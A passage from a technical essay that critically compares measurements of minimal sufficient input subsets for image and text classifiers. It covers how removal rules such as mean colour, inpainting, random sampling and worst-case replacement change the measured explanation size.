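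| Network | Mean size | Qualifying images (of 10,000) | Mean size after calibration | Qualifying images after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 2.36% | 7,829 | 2.94% | 5,805 |
| ResNet18 | 2.53% | 8,596 | 3.54% | 5,934 |
| VGG16 | 2.18% | 9,048 | 8.26% | 23 |

Before calibration, the average subset thus had between 22 and 26 pixels.

For ImageNet they used an Inception v3 network that takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, together with the gradient-based shortcut, which works as follows. Let M be a mask that has a 1 for each removed pixel and a 0 for each kept one. With the mean colour coded as zero, the masked image is x(1 − M), and the network's confidence f has a slope with respect to each entry of M:

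∂f/∂Mᵢ = −xᵢ · ∂f/∂zᵢ

Here xᵢ is the original pixel, zᵢ is the same pixel in the masked image, and the dot sums over the three colour channels. A large positive slope means fading the pixel towards grey would raise the confidence. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all pixels. The search removes the 100 pixels with the largest slopes, recomputes the slopes, and repeats until no pixels are left, which takes 895 rounds. The restoring phase works as usual, except that it restores pixels in batches.

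The ranking can be wrong because the slope describes a slight fading of one pixel, while the search removes 100 pixels completely. At a threshold of 0.9, the average subset covered 9.14% of the image, or about 8,200 pixels. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40% for "English foxhound".

Many of the ImageNet subsets lie outside the object. For a pizza, the pixels follow the edge of the plate and the table behind it. For a giant panda, they include bamboo, and for a traffic light, they are in the sky.

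### Real patterns or artefacts of masking

Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns of the benchmarks, which networks can use but people can't see. Their main evidence is that new networks trained only on selected pixels classify test images masked in the same way almost as well as ordinary networks classify full images, though the positions of the selected pixels might themselves reveal the class. Alternatively, the subsets could be artefacts. Networks may respond erratically to scattered pixels on a grey background, and the search may select the responses that happen to favour the class. Both explanations could be partly right, since a subset can contain a real pattern and also produce an erratic response that favours the class.

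Some striking results fit both readings. When the researchers kept only the best 5% of the pixels in every CIFAR-10 test image, average confidence in the predicted class rose by 0.035 for ResNet20, 0.016 for ResNet18 and 0.012 for VGG16. They see this as a sign of severe overinterpretation. But the linear model above is also more confident on its best pixels than on the full image, and unfamiliar inputs cause it no problems. The networks' accuracy on these subsets is within half a percentage point of their accuracy on full images, but this is not independent evidence either, because the search preserves whatever class the network predicted, right or wrong, and therefore most of the accuracy.

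#### Random pixels and other networks

When the same networks are given a random 5% of the pixels, their accuracy falls to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. So their accuracy depends on which pixels are left on the grey background.

Given only random dots from CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set of 2,000 images divided equally among the classes, ResNet20 scored exactly 10.00% in every run. Independent guesses would make the score vary by about 0.7 percentage points from run to run. A network that gave every image the same answer would always score 10%, and ResNet20 probably did something close to this, which suggests a strong missingness bias towards one class. Such a bias would make subsets smaller for that class and larger for the others, and Carter and colleagues found that subset size differs considerably between predicted classes.

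New networks trained on randomly masked images classify about half of them correctly, so random pixels contain information that the original networks can't use. This supports one premise of the artefact reading, that the original networks' behaviour on sparse dots is a poor guide to how they use a photograph.

Poor transfer between networks is more direct evidence that the subsets are artefacts. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random starting point, classified only 25.8% of the same masked images correctly. A ResNet20 scored 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%, so sharing an architecture didn't help. Carter and colleagues infer that the data contain many different patterns and that each network learns its own selection. This is possible, and the scores are well above chance, so the subsets do contain some evidence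 that other networks can use. But the two ResNet18s give the same label to most full photographs, and the simplest explanation for their disagreement on the masked images is that each responds to unfamiliar images in its own way.

A subset that doesn't transfer to other networks may still correctly describe the one it came from. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) distinguishes masks trained against a fixed classifier, which show what matters to that classifier, from masks trained against a changing pool of classifiers, which show what could matter to any of them. Carter and colleagues' search uses a fixed classifier, but their claim about patterns in the benchmark concerns all classifiers. The transfer test weakens that claim but not what the search shows about the one classifier.

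Carter and colleagues also ran the search on a network trained to resist adversarial examples, and its subsets looked just as meaningless. If the subsets exploited the same weakness as ordinary adversarial attacks, this network would probably need more recognisable ones. The result is only weak evidence that the subsets contain real patterns, because such training protects against imperceptible changes, not against the replacement of nearly every pixel.

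#### What people see in the subsets

Four people classified 100 CIFAR-10 images from which the search had removed at least half of the pixels. They got 19.2% right with 5% of the pixels left, 40.0% with 30%, and 68.2% with 50%. People classify about 94% of full images correctly. The researchers suggest that people did better than chance with 5% because of colour, since blue pixels make an aeroplane, a ship or a bird more likely.

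This shows that people can't see what the networks respond to, but both readings predict that. There was also no comparison with random pixels. People might do equally badly on any scattered 5% of a tiny photograph, and the result would then be due more to the masking than to the particular pixels the networks need.

#### Smaller subsets for wrong answers

On CIFAR-10, images a network misclassified had smaller subsets than images it classified correctly, at every threshold tested. Carter and colleagues regard this as evidence that small subsets are a practical problem. The networks were less confident on the misclassified images, and lower confidence should normally lead to a larger subset, so overconfidence can't explain the difference.

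Kelly and colleagues found the opposite in a study of 15 networks on ImageNet, where the subsets for wrong answers were larger by 2.6% of the image area. The choice of images may be one reason. Carter and colleagues measure only images that reach the threshold, so at 0.99 their misclassified group contains only high-confidence mistakes. Kelly and colleagues use no threshold and include low-confidence mistakes. The datasets and searches also differ, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule about subset size and error.

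### Calibration, input dropout and ensembles

A network might assign high confidence to tiny subsets because it is overconfident on all inputs. To test this, Carter and colleagues calibrated their networks by temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant T. They chose T so that confidence matched accuracy on held-out photographs. For an overconfident network, T is greater than 1, so with two classes, a confidence of 0.99 requires a logit margin of 4.6T before scaling instead of 4.6. Calibration therefore acts like a higher threshold. It never changes the top class, and for a given image it can't make the smallest sufficient subset smaller.

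ResNet18's mean size rose from 2.53% to 3.54%, but the two averages cover different images because about 2,700 images no longer reached 0.99. Measuring how much each subset grew would require comparing the same images before and after. For VGG16, the mean nearly quadrupled, but only 23 images were left.

Carter and colleagues point out that the subsets found after calibration are still far too small for people to recognise. This rules out ordinary overconfidence as the main cause. It is only weak evidence for or against artefacts, because the researchers fitted T on complete photographs. A network can be well calibrated on photographs and still assign a confidence of 0.99 to dots on a grey background without good reason.

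Two other changes made the subsets larger. The first was input dropout, which the researchers used in both training and testing to set each pixel to zero with a probability of 0.2. For ResNet18, accuracy on normal test images fell from 95.2% to 94.2%, while accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially corrupted images, rose from 75.1% to 80.4%. The researchers conjecture that dropout disrupts the spurious patterns in the data. Another possible explanation, in line with the artefact reading, is that the network has seen images with gaps in training, so it responds to them less erratically and the search finds fewer small subsets that pass the threshold by accident. Finally, if dropout was also active during the search, some of the kept pixels would disappear in each run, and a subset would need spare pixels to stay above the threshold.

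Training on partly hidden images doesn't always lead to larger subsets. The ConvNeXt-V2 and EVA networks had the smallest subsets in Kelly and colleagues' study, even though their families were pretrained on such images. This training may make subsets larger by removing accidental responses, but it may also make them smaller by teaching a network to recognise an object from a fragment.

The second change was to combine networks into ensembles by averaging their logits. An ensemble of five ResNet18s reached 96.1% accuracy and needed larger subsets than its members did. Carter and colleagues suggest that each member relies on its own signal and that the ensemble needs several of these signals at once. The effect of averaging supports this explanation. If a subset gives one member a margin of 8 and the other four a margin of 0, the ensemble's margin is 1.6. With two classes, that is a confidence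 of 0.83, far below 0.99.

But averaging would also enlarge the subsets if the networks were responding to accidents rather than real patterns. If the margins of five networks vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.45, and reaching a margin of 4.6 by chance becomes practically impossible. The growth of the subsets shows that the networks respond to different pixels, as the transfer test had already shown, but not whether those pixels carry real patterns.

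The overinterpretation paper measured all its CIFAR-10 and ImageNet subset sizes by replacing removed pixels with the same mean colour, so they can't show how much of the effect is due to that colour. A more direct test would keep the selected pixels, fill the rest of the image in another way, and check whether the network still gives the same answer. Recent work has moved towards such tests. Trędowicz and colleagues keep the highest-ranked 10% or 20% of pixels and fill the others with values estimated from their surroundings, plus noise, to avoid the artefacts of a constant colour.

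### Where the selected pixels lie

The position of the pixels depends on details of the search unrelated to the photograph. ResNet20's 5% subsets clustered along the bottom edge of the image. Carter and colleagues suspected that ties were responsible. Often several pixels are equally harmless to remove, and a program that always removes the first one in reading order would leave the bottom rows until last. When they repeated the search on 1,000 images, adding random noise to the network's outputs with a standard deviation of one millionth, just enough to break the ties at random, the pixels moved towards the centre.

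When a change of one millionth moves the subset to another part of the image, many subsets must be about equally good. The search returns one of them, so the first subset's position can't have been especially important to the network.

The two search methods also find pixels in different places. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-based search found pixels near the edges, even though it removed only one pixel at a time, while the exhaustive search with the same network did not. The researchers correctly reply that both sets of pixels are sufficient, since each one passed when tested on the network. This supports the claim that tiny sufficient subsets exist, but not claims about which part of the image the network relies on. The ImageNet subsets also cluster along the borders, which the researchers take as evidence that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But those subsets come from the gradient-based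 search, which moves towards the edges on CIFAR-10 as well, so the search itself may have produced some of the clustering.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of search, which identifies the objects themselves. It is the full version of ReX, the program used for several of the measurements in the previous section. ReX divides an image at random into four rectangles, tests all their combinations, and subdivides the smallest combination that the classifier still assigns to the original class, continuing until the rectangles have fewer than 10 pixels. It repeats this from 20 random starting divisions and averages the results into a map that ranks the image's pixels. Because the map is built from rectangles, high-ranking pixels tend to lie close together.

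For a ResNet50 on VOC2012, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the objects, 64% of the pixels in ReX's subsets lay inside the outlines. This shows that subsets containing a few per cent of an image's pixels need not consist of sky and borders when the search works with compact regions. It doesn't refute the findings on Inception v3, which is a different network.

Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, search over superpixels, which are compact regions, and still find some background regions that are enough for the network to answer "leaf beetle". A whole patch of background is harder to dismiss as an accident than scattered pixels, so it is better evidence that networks use real but irrelevant patterns.

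### Newer measurements

Chockler and colleagues report that ReX's explanations average between 3% and 5% of the image, but this holds for only two of their three networks. Across four datasets, the averages were 3.0% to 4.3% for ResNet50, 2.9% to 3.6% for ConvNeXt-Large, and 14.0% to 22.1% for a vision transformer. A subset counts as sufficient if the network's top class stays the same, however low the confidence.

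They also ran an experiment that isolates the effect of the ranking. They took the pixel rankings of nine methods and restored pixels in each order until ResNet50 returned to its original class, with the same images and the same test of sufficiency. On ImageNet, the average sizes were:

| Source of the ranking | Mean size |
|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% |
| Grad-CAM (a heat map from the network's last convolutional layer) | 4.9% |
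| LIME (a simple local model fitted to superpixels) | 6.5% |
| RISE | 10.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% |
| KernelSHAP (an estimate of each feature's average contribution) | 66.9% |

The worst ranking gives a subset twenty times as large as the best ranking does, although the network's decision is the same throughout. Only the smallest size is close to being informative about the network. The larger sizes mostly measure how poorly a ranking suits this task.

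Kawano and colleagues, who tested the white, black, random and average replacements described in the previous section, count subsets instead of measuring their size. Their program repeatedly splits the visible area into 16 superpixels and removes the one that matters least, until any further removal would change the predicted class. It then sets this region aside and searches the rest of the image for another. Across a range of ImageNet networks, the number of these regions, which they call minimal sufficient views, had a rank correlation of 0.93 with accuracy.

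The number of sufficient regions that don't overlap also limits the size of the smallest one. If an image has six, the smallest covers at most a sixth of it. This limit depends on the settings, though, because they change the count. One photograph of a cat has six such regions with the standard settings, three when the program uses eight superpixels per split, and seven or eight when it splits the image without regard to its content.

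### Why the percentages can't be ranked

It would be tempting to line up the published averages and conclude that some networks need less evidence than others.

| Measurement | Unit | Replacement value | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | pixel | dataset mean | probability of 0.99 | 2.5% |
| Carter and colleagues, Inception v3 on ImageNet | pixel, in batches of 100 | dataset mean | probability of 0.9 | 9.1% |
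| Chockler and colleagues, ResNet50 on ImageNet | pixel | preset value | same top class | 3.3% |
| Chockler and colleagues, vision transformer on ImageNet | pixel | preset value | same top class | 16.9% |
| Kelly and colleagues, Inception v3 on ImageNet | pixel | zero after preprocessing | same top class | 23.9% |
| Kawano and colleagues, ResNet-101 on ImageNet | superpixel | training average | same top class | number of regions |

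The two Inception v3 figures show the problem with this. Kelly and colleagues accept any confidence as long as the top class stays the same, while Carter and colleagues require 0.9. The looser requirement should give smaller subsets, but Kelly and colleagues' mean is more than two and a half times as large, so something else must outweigh the threshold. It could be the search, since the gradient-based method can scatter its pixels while ReX builds on rectangles. It could also be the replacement colour, the particular trained weights, or the images, because Carter and colleagues measured only images the network had classified with a confidence of at least 0.9. The published figures don't separate these causes.

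Even the order of the architectures differs between two studies that use the same program. In Chockler and colleagues' results, the vision transformer needs five times as much of an ImageNet photograph as ResNet50. In Kelly and colleagues' results, a larger vision transformer needs 9.9% of the image, while three versions of ResNet152 need between 13.4% and 14.4%. Kelly and colleagues also report that the subsets contain different pixels for different networks. The average Dice coefficient (0 for separate sets, 1 for identical ones) for pairs of architectures lies between 0.14 and 0.30. This is still more overlap than expected by chance, which is about 0.05 for two random subsets that each cover 5% of an image.

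A relative threshold, such as 90% of the original score in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, isn't comparable with the top-class test either. If a network gave the right class a probability of 0.3 on the full input, a subset that gave it 0.27 would meet the 90% threshold but fail the top-class test if another class had 0.5.

The same percentage can also mean very different numbers of pixels, depending on the image's resolution. The 2.5% for CIFAR-10 is 26 pixels, while the 9.1% for Inception v3 is more than 8,000, about as many as in eight complete CIFAR-10 images. If each pixel of a photograph became a block of four identical pixels, and the network averaged each block before processing it, a subset of whole blocks would cover the same percentage with four times as many pixels. But a search over single pixels could now keep part of a block, so the percentage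 might change too.

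## Replacing features with many values: inpainting, sampling and worst cases

Replacing the removed pixels with grey tests the kept pixels against only one possible replacement. The kept pixels might preserve the model's decision when the rest of the image is grey but not when it is grass, or the other way round, so some removal rules consider many replacements. These rules can use a generative model to inpaint content that fits the surroundings, draw values at random, or require the kept features to preserve the decision for every value the researcher permits.

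### Inpainting

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used an inpainter (a generative model that fills gaps in images) to search for small regions that preserve a classifier's decision. If S is the set of kept pixels, they want the average of

f_c(x_S, z), with z drawn from p(z | x_S)

where z is a possible content of the gap and p(z | x_S) is its distribution in natural images that contain the kept pixels. Covert and colleagues favour the same average. Nobody knows this distribution for real photographs, so the inpainter supplies approximate samples.

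Their method, FIDO, gives each pixel its own probability of being kept. It draws a batch of random masks, fills in the removed pixels, runs the classifier, and shifts the probabilities towards masks that preserve the classification while keeping few pixels. Chang and colleagues also searched for the smallest region whose removal changes the classification, and found more artefacts. They suspect this search is too easy to satisfy, because an accidental pattern can push the classifier towards any of the 999 other classes, whereas preserving the classification requires evidence for one particular class.

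To compare fills, they drew the smallest box around the selected pixels, enlarged its contents to full size, and divided the box's share of the image by the network's confidence in the enlarged crop. The typical ratio fell from about 2.3 with the mean colour to about 1 with their strongest inpainter. The crop contains no removed pixels, so the score doesn't favour any fill. But one stray dot in a corner stretches the box across the whole image, so a lower ratio may mean fewer stray dots rather than fewer selected pixels.

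Chang and colleagues also removed random pixels from 1,000 images. Confidence in the right class stayed higher when generative models filled the gaps than when the fill was the mean colour, blur or noise. If arbitrary pixels preserve the class more easily, smaller sets will pass the test, so inpainting should give a smaller measured size than those fills. This may be partly harmless, because the network handles natural-looking images better. But the inpainter may also reconstruct the removed object from the remaining pixels, so the network classifies evidence that is supposed to be absent in the search. Picard and colleagues reject inpainting for this reason.

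Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, saw this happen when they removed everything but the bird from 50 photographs and filled in the background with the same inpainter that FIDO uses. The new backgrounds contained feathers and beaks. They attribute this to the task, since the inpainter was trained to fill holes using the surrounding scenery, not to generate scenery around an object.

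The inpainter removes evidence fairly well on the task it was trained for. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filled the hole in four ways. An Inception-v3 network still classified 26.4% of the images correctly after blurring, 13.3% after greying, 8.9% after inpainting and 4.4% after noise. But a sufficient subset often covers only a few per cent of the image, so the inpainter has to generate nearly everything around it.

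Flat colours can also err in the other direction, making sufficient subsets look too large. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a network gives "freight car" a probability of 0.832. Covering the background with grey patches cuts this to 0.003, although the car is still visible. The drop is smaller when the inpainter fills the same patches. With grey patches, the car would therefore not count as a sufficient subset.

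Inpainting can also inflate the measured size by adding evidence for another class. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) deliberately fills removed regions with the classifier's second-ranked class, using Stable Diffusion, an image generator that follows text prompts. The method removes at most half of the image, because with larger gaps the generator often produces that class "by simply adding another object". An inpainter without such a prompt would probably do so less often, but a search for small subsets leaves it far more than half of the image to fill. If it did add a complete object from another class, the kept pixels would have to outweigh that object.

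As with black patches on brain scans, the direction of the error can depend on the class. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites medical work that uses inpainting to replace lesions with realistic healthy tissue. If such an inpainter were used to remove features, it would fill every gap with evidence for "healthy". Compared with a fill that favours neither class, it would make the sufficient subset larger for a "diseased" verdict and smaller for a "healthy" one.

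In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) build generative inpainting into LIME and report that the altered images lie closer to the data and the explanations improve. It is less clear how much inpainting changes the size of the smallest sufficient subset, because Chang and colleagues control the size with a penalty on kept pixels instead of a confidence threshold, and Agarwal and Nguyen evaluate heat maps.

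### Sampled sufficiency

A single fill can happen to suit the class, so a stricter test uses many. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, define a probabilistic form of sufficiency. A set S passes if

Pr[the top class on (x_S, z) equals the top class on x] ≥ 1 − δ

where z is a random draw for the removed features and δ is the share of failures that the researcher accepts. This is different from averaging the model's confidence over the draws, because the definition only counts how often the decision survives.

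The four-feature model from earlier shows how the size depends on δ. Its logit is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3, the input is (2, 2, 2, 2), and the decision stays the same as long as the logit is positive. Each removed feature is replaced with −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others.

| Features kept | Possible logits | Draws that preserve the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 to 1 | 6.25% |
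| 1 | −4 to 2 | 12.5% |
| 2 | −1 to 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 2 or 4 | 100% |
| 4 | 5 | 100% |

The explanation size is 2 if the decision must hold in 75% of draws and 3 if it must hold in 90%. Replacing every removed feature with 0, the average value, also gives size 2, but this ignores the draws in which both removed features are negative. With two features kept, the average confidence is 0.67, so the set would fail a threshold of 0.7 on average confidence even though the decision holds in 75% of draws.

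In practice, a program estimates the probability from a limited number of draws. A subset that preserves the decision only 80% of the time passes ten draws in a row about 11% of the time. A search that tries thousands of subsets will find many that pass by chance, so the final subset needs to be tested again on new draws.

#### Independent and conditional draws

The distribution of z is a separate choice. Independent sampling draws z without regard to the kept features, for example by filling the removed region with the same region of a random training image. Conditional sampling draws z only from contents that occur together with the kept features, which an inpainter approximates.

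Suppose that the features in the four-feature model's data are always equal, with all four at 2 in half of the cases and at −1 in the other half. With independent sampling, keeping two features preserves the decision in only half of the draws, because the other two are both −1 in the rest. If the decision must be preserved in 90% of draws, the size is 3. With conditional sampling, the size is 1, because the correlations in the data restore the other three features to 2 when one feature is kept at 2.

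Correlations can also make the subset larger. For example, suppose a model flags patients who have a rare disease but a normal blood test. The test is normal for 91% of all patients but for only 20% of those with the disease. If we draw a flagged patient's test result independently of the disease, the decision stays the same in 91% of draws, so the disease alone is sufficient at a 90% threshold. If we draw it from patients with the disease, the decision stays the same in only 20% of draws, so the subset must include the test result too.

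### The dispute over impossible inputs

Independent sampling produces combinations that never occur, such as an unmarried husband in census data. Researchers disagree about whether we can learn anything useful about a model from its output on such inputs. The debate has mostly been about Shapley values, which score a feature by its average contribution over all orders in which the features could be added. Shapley values need a removal rule, as sufficient subsets do, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the choice of rule as often the most consequential one in the method.

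Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend independent sampling. They distinguish the true features of a person or object from the numbers fed into the program. Only the numbers cause the output, so they argue that to measure the effect of one input, we should set its value and draw the others from their usual distribution, without adjusting them to match. On this view, impossible combinations of values are legitimate for testing a function, and software that samples independently "as an approximation" to conditional sampling is already using the right method.

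Their main example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ on data in which the two features are always equal. Conditional sampling assigns part of the credit to x₂, which the function ignores. The same happens with sufficient subsets. With conditional sampling, {x₂} always preserves the output, because x₂ reveals x₁. With independent sampling, {x₂} preserves the output only half of the time, and {x₁} is the only sufficient set of size 1. Both rules give the same size here, but conditional sampling allows an explanation made up entirely of a feature the function never uses.

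Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, in which independent sampling came closer to the true contributions. But they define a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the mean, which is exactly what independent sampling yields for a linear model. The experiments therefore confirm the calculation but do not test whether the definition is a good one.

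Opponents object that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs is irrelevant to its use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland hold that testing a model in regions without data gives implausibly large scores to highly correlated features.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. They recommend independent sampling for an applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan. They trained a model on records from a lending site, ranked each applicant's features by both methods, and replaced up to ten of the top-ranked features with their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the independent ranking. This test suits independent sampling by design because it changes each feature without adjusting the others, but an applicant may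 well care about that kind of change.

For scientific discovery, they recommend conditional sampling. They used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. With a sparse model, which picks a few genes from each correlated group, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 than independent sampling did. But a different model that spreads its weight over correlated genes achieved similar results with independent sampling. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

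In Janzing and colleagues' data, the two features are always equal, so the functions f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and g(x₁, x₂) = x₂ agree on every input that can occur. If explanations must depend only on behaviour on possible inputs, f and g must have the same explanations. But they must have different explanations if an explanation must never include a feature that the function ignores. No removal rule can meet both requirements, even with better data or a better generative model.

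The two rules therefore measure different kinds of size. The conditional size is how much of the input someone who knows the data would need to see to predict the output. The independent size is how much of the input must stay fixed to keep the output from changing while the rest varies freely. Either could be useful, but readers can't tell from a percentage alone which one was measured.

Both rules also have practical problems with neural networks. The linear models in these experiments behave predictably on any input, so the experiments don't test what happens when a network responds erratically to an impossible combination of values. A search over independently filled images can exploit such responses, just as it can with a flat colour. Conditional sampling avoids many of them but needs a model of the data, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*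 (2023) lists as a disadvantage compared with independent sampling. For photographs, that model would be an inpainter, which makes errors of its own.

### Worst-case sufficiency

The strictest test requires the decision to survive every permitted replacement. Let V be the set of permitted values for the removed features. A set S is sufficient over V if

f(x_S, z) gives the same decision as f(x) for every z in V

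Bassan and colleagues call this a robust sufficient reason when V contains all values within a fixed distance of the original input. They mention safety-critical systems as the main use, since a single combination of values that flips the decision could matter there. Other work allows every value a feature can take.

#### Why permitting more values never shrinks the size

Let W be a larger set that contains V. If S is sufficient over W, the decision survives every replacement in W. Every replacement in V is also in W, so the decision survives all of those too, and S is sufficient over V. Each sufficient set under the stricter test therefore remains available under the looser one. If m(V) is the size of the smallest sufficient set over V, it follows that

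m(V) ≤ m(W)

Enlarging the set of permitted values can leave the minimum unchanged or raise it, but never lower it.

A fixed replacement value is the special case in which V contains one value. If W includes that value, the smallest subset for the fixed value is never larger than the smallest subset for the worst case over W. The smallest subset for sampling is also never larger if every draw comes from W, because a subset that preserves the decision for every value in W preserves it in 100% of draws.

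The argument says nothing about a fixed value outside W. In the four-feature model, the sizes for several sets of permitted values are:

| Permitted values for each removed feature | Explanation size |
|---|---|
| only 0 | 2 |
| 0 to 2 | 2 |
| −1 to 2 | 3 |
| −3 to 2 | 4 |
| 1.88 to 2.12 | 0 |

For the range from −1 to 2, the worst case occurs when all removed features are −1. The logit is then 2 with three features kept and −1 with two. In the last row, even the worst values give a logit of 4.52 with no features kept, so the empty set is sufficient. Setting removed features to 0, which lies outside that row's narrow range, requires keeping two features. The worst case over a narrow range can therefore be far milder than an ordinary fixed value.

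The proof also applies only to the smallest sufficient sets, so a search that doesn't find the smallest set for a fixed value could return a larger subset than it does for the worst case.

#### What the test costs

Worst-case sufficiency removes one complication of backward selection. If the permitted values include the original ones, adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, because the test has already covered the case in which that feature has its original value. Deleting features one at a time until no more can be removed therefore always leaves a set that contains no smaller sufficient set, though it may not be the smallest sufficient set overall. The tiny region that Kelly and Chockler found, whose classification changed from ladybug to newt when they added more pixels, could not have passed such a test.

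Checking even one set is difficult. An adversarial attack may find a replacement that flips the decision, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no such replacement exists. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient set for a neural network is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for worst-case sufficiency and NPᴾᴾ-hard for sampled sufficiency. Theorists believe both classes include problems much harder than those in NP, which contains the fixed-value problem.

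### Training a network to select its own subset

To avoid a slow search, Bassan and colleagues train their self-explaining networks with a method that they call sufficient subset training. For each training image, it works as follows:

1. The network outputs its class probabilities and a score between 0 and 1 for every pixel.
2. The pixels that score at least 0.5 form the subset.
3. The training program replaces all the other pixels and runs the network again on the result.
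4. It adjusts the network to reduce a weighted sum of three losses.

The combined loss is

L = L_pred + λ·L_faith + ξ·L_card

L_pred is the error on the true label. L_faith is large when the predictions on the masked and full images differ. L_card, the sum of the pixel scores, penalises large subsets. The researchers set λ to 1 and searched for a good value of ξ.

In step 3, the program replaces the removed pixels with zeros or random values, or runs an adversarial attack that repeatedly nudges them in the direction that most damages the prediction. In the image experiments, the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.12. Bassan and colleagues trained a separate network for each of these three methods on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. They define faithfulness as the share of test images on which the subset is sufficient under the method used.

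| Removal rule in training and testing | Mean size | Faithfulness | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 23.69% | 96.52% | −1.26 |
| Uniform random values | 0.65% | 99.11% | +0.36 |
| Worst case within 0.12 | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the mean sizes are about 186, 5 and 11 pixels. The single fixed value gives by far the largest subsets, and the worst case gives one of the smallest.

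This is consistent with the ordering proof. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the attack can only lower a white stroke to 0.88, so zero is not among the stroke's permitted values. Almost the whole digit stays legible, and the network needs little more than resistance to small disturbances, which this training provides. An 11-pixel subset therefore doesn't mean that 11 pixels alone are enough to recognise a digit.

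Bassan and colleagues suggest that writing zeros biases the network towards unfamiliar inputs, and that the other two rules do so less. That seems plausible for the attack, which barely changes the image. It is less convincing for uniform noise, since a few original pixels among random ones look nothing like a digit, while black is the normal background colour in MNIST. The five-pixel result may instead come from the training, since a network that both selects the pixels and classifies the result might learn to encode the class in its choice of pixels.

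A better comparison holds the network and the subset fixed and changes only the test. Bassan and colleagues ran three existing search methods on ordinarily trained MNIST networks and checked the subsets they found under all three rules. One of the methods, Anchors, looks for features that preserve a prediction with high probability. Another is a gradient search based on *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*.

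| Search | Mean size | Sufficient in the worst case within 0.12 | Sufficient with random values | Sufficient with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98% | 97.51% | 91.06% | 16.06% |
| Carter and colleagues' backward selection | 2.35% | 98.08% | 90.72% | 46.1% |
| Gradient search | 40.36% | 97.56% | 94.11% | 16.72% |

The gradient search keeps 40% of the pixels. Five out of six of its subsets fail when the other pixels are set to zero, but nearly all of its subsets pass the supposed worst case. This is strong evidence that the removal rule matters, because nothing else changes along a row. The worst-case pass rates are probably a little too high, since an attack can miss a replacement that flips the decision.

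The order of the sizes is reversed on text. Bassan and colleagues trained a language model, BERT, on film reviews and SNLI, a benchmark in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Their fixed value was BERT's mask symbol, which replaced hidden words during its original training.

| Task | Mask symbol: size | Mask symbol: faithfulness | Random words: size | Random words: faithfulness |
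|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 28.96% | 98.05% | 49.7% | 95.67% |
| SNLI | 39% | 95.88% | 53.69% | 95.35% |

They explain that random words are a harder test because some of them push a negative review towards "positive". In one of their examples, "don't" and "off" are among the few words that suffice when mask symbols replace the rest. When random words replace the rest, the subset contains longer negative phrases such as "really hard" and "wandering off the tv".

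Some of these sizes may come from the training settings rather than the rule. When ξ is close to zero, the pixel scores hardly move from their random starting values, and with a cut-off of 0.5 about half of the pixels enter the subset. Bassan and colleagues observed this on MNIST. Their two results for random words, 49.7% for film reviews and 53.69% for SNLI, are suspiciously close to half. If the penalty was too weak in those runs, a stronger one might have given much smaller subsets, possibly with lower faithfulness.

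The mean sizes also include subsets that are not sufficient. On ImageNet, the network trained against the attack keeps 0.46% of the pixels, but only 80.88% of its subsets are sufficient even under that mild rule, and its accuracy is 4.7 percentage points lower than without the method. Training takes about twice as much computation as usual, and more with the attack, but the trained network produces a subset almost instantly, whereas Carter and colleagues' search took over four minutes per ImageNet image.

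### Worst cases over realistic inputs

A worst-case test over all possible values includes inputs that will never occur, and a single one of these can disqualify an otherwise sufficient subset. Several researchers have therefore restricted the test to realistic inputs. This restriction can never make the smallest sufficient set larger, as the ordering proof shows.

*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) contains a version of this result for models with yes-or-no features. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the explanation "the patient takes A and does not take B" shrinks to "the patient takes A". In the extreme case, a constraint makes one feature imply all the others, which reduces an explanation from n features to 1.

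The size of the explanation depends on how the test treats impossible inputs. Gorji and Rubin ignore them, which gives the smallest explanations. Counting them as failures gives the largest. They compare the options on a decision tree that predicts the outcome of head injuries. For one patient, the explanation has four conditions if the test includes impossible inputs and uses the tree's output for them. Two of these conditions rule out age groups 6 and 7. If the test ignores impossible inputs, "age group 1" can replace both, and three conditions are enough. If impossible inputs count as failures, the explanation must include the value of every category variable, because leaving any of them open would allow a patient with two ages or none.

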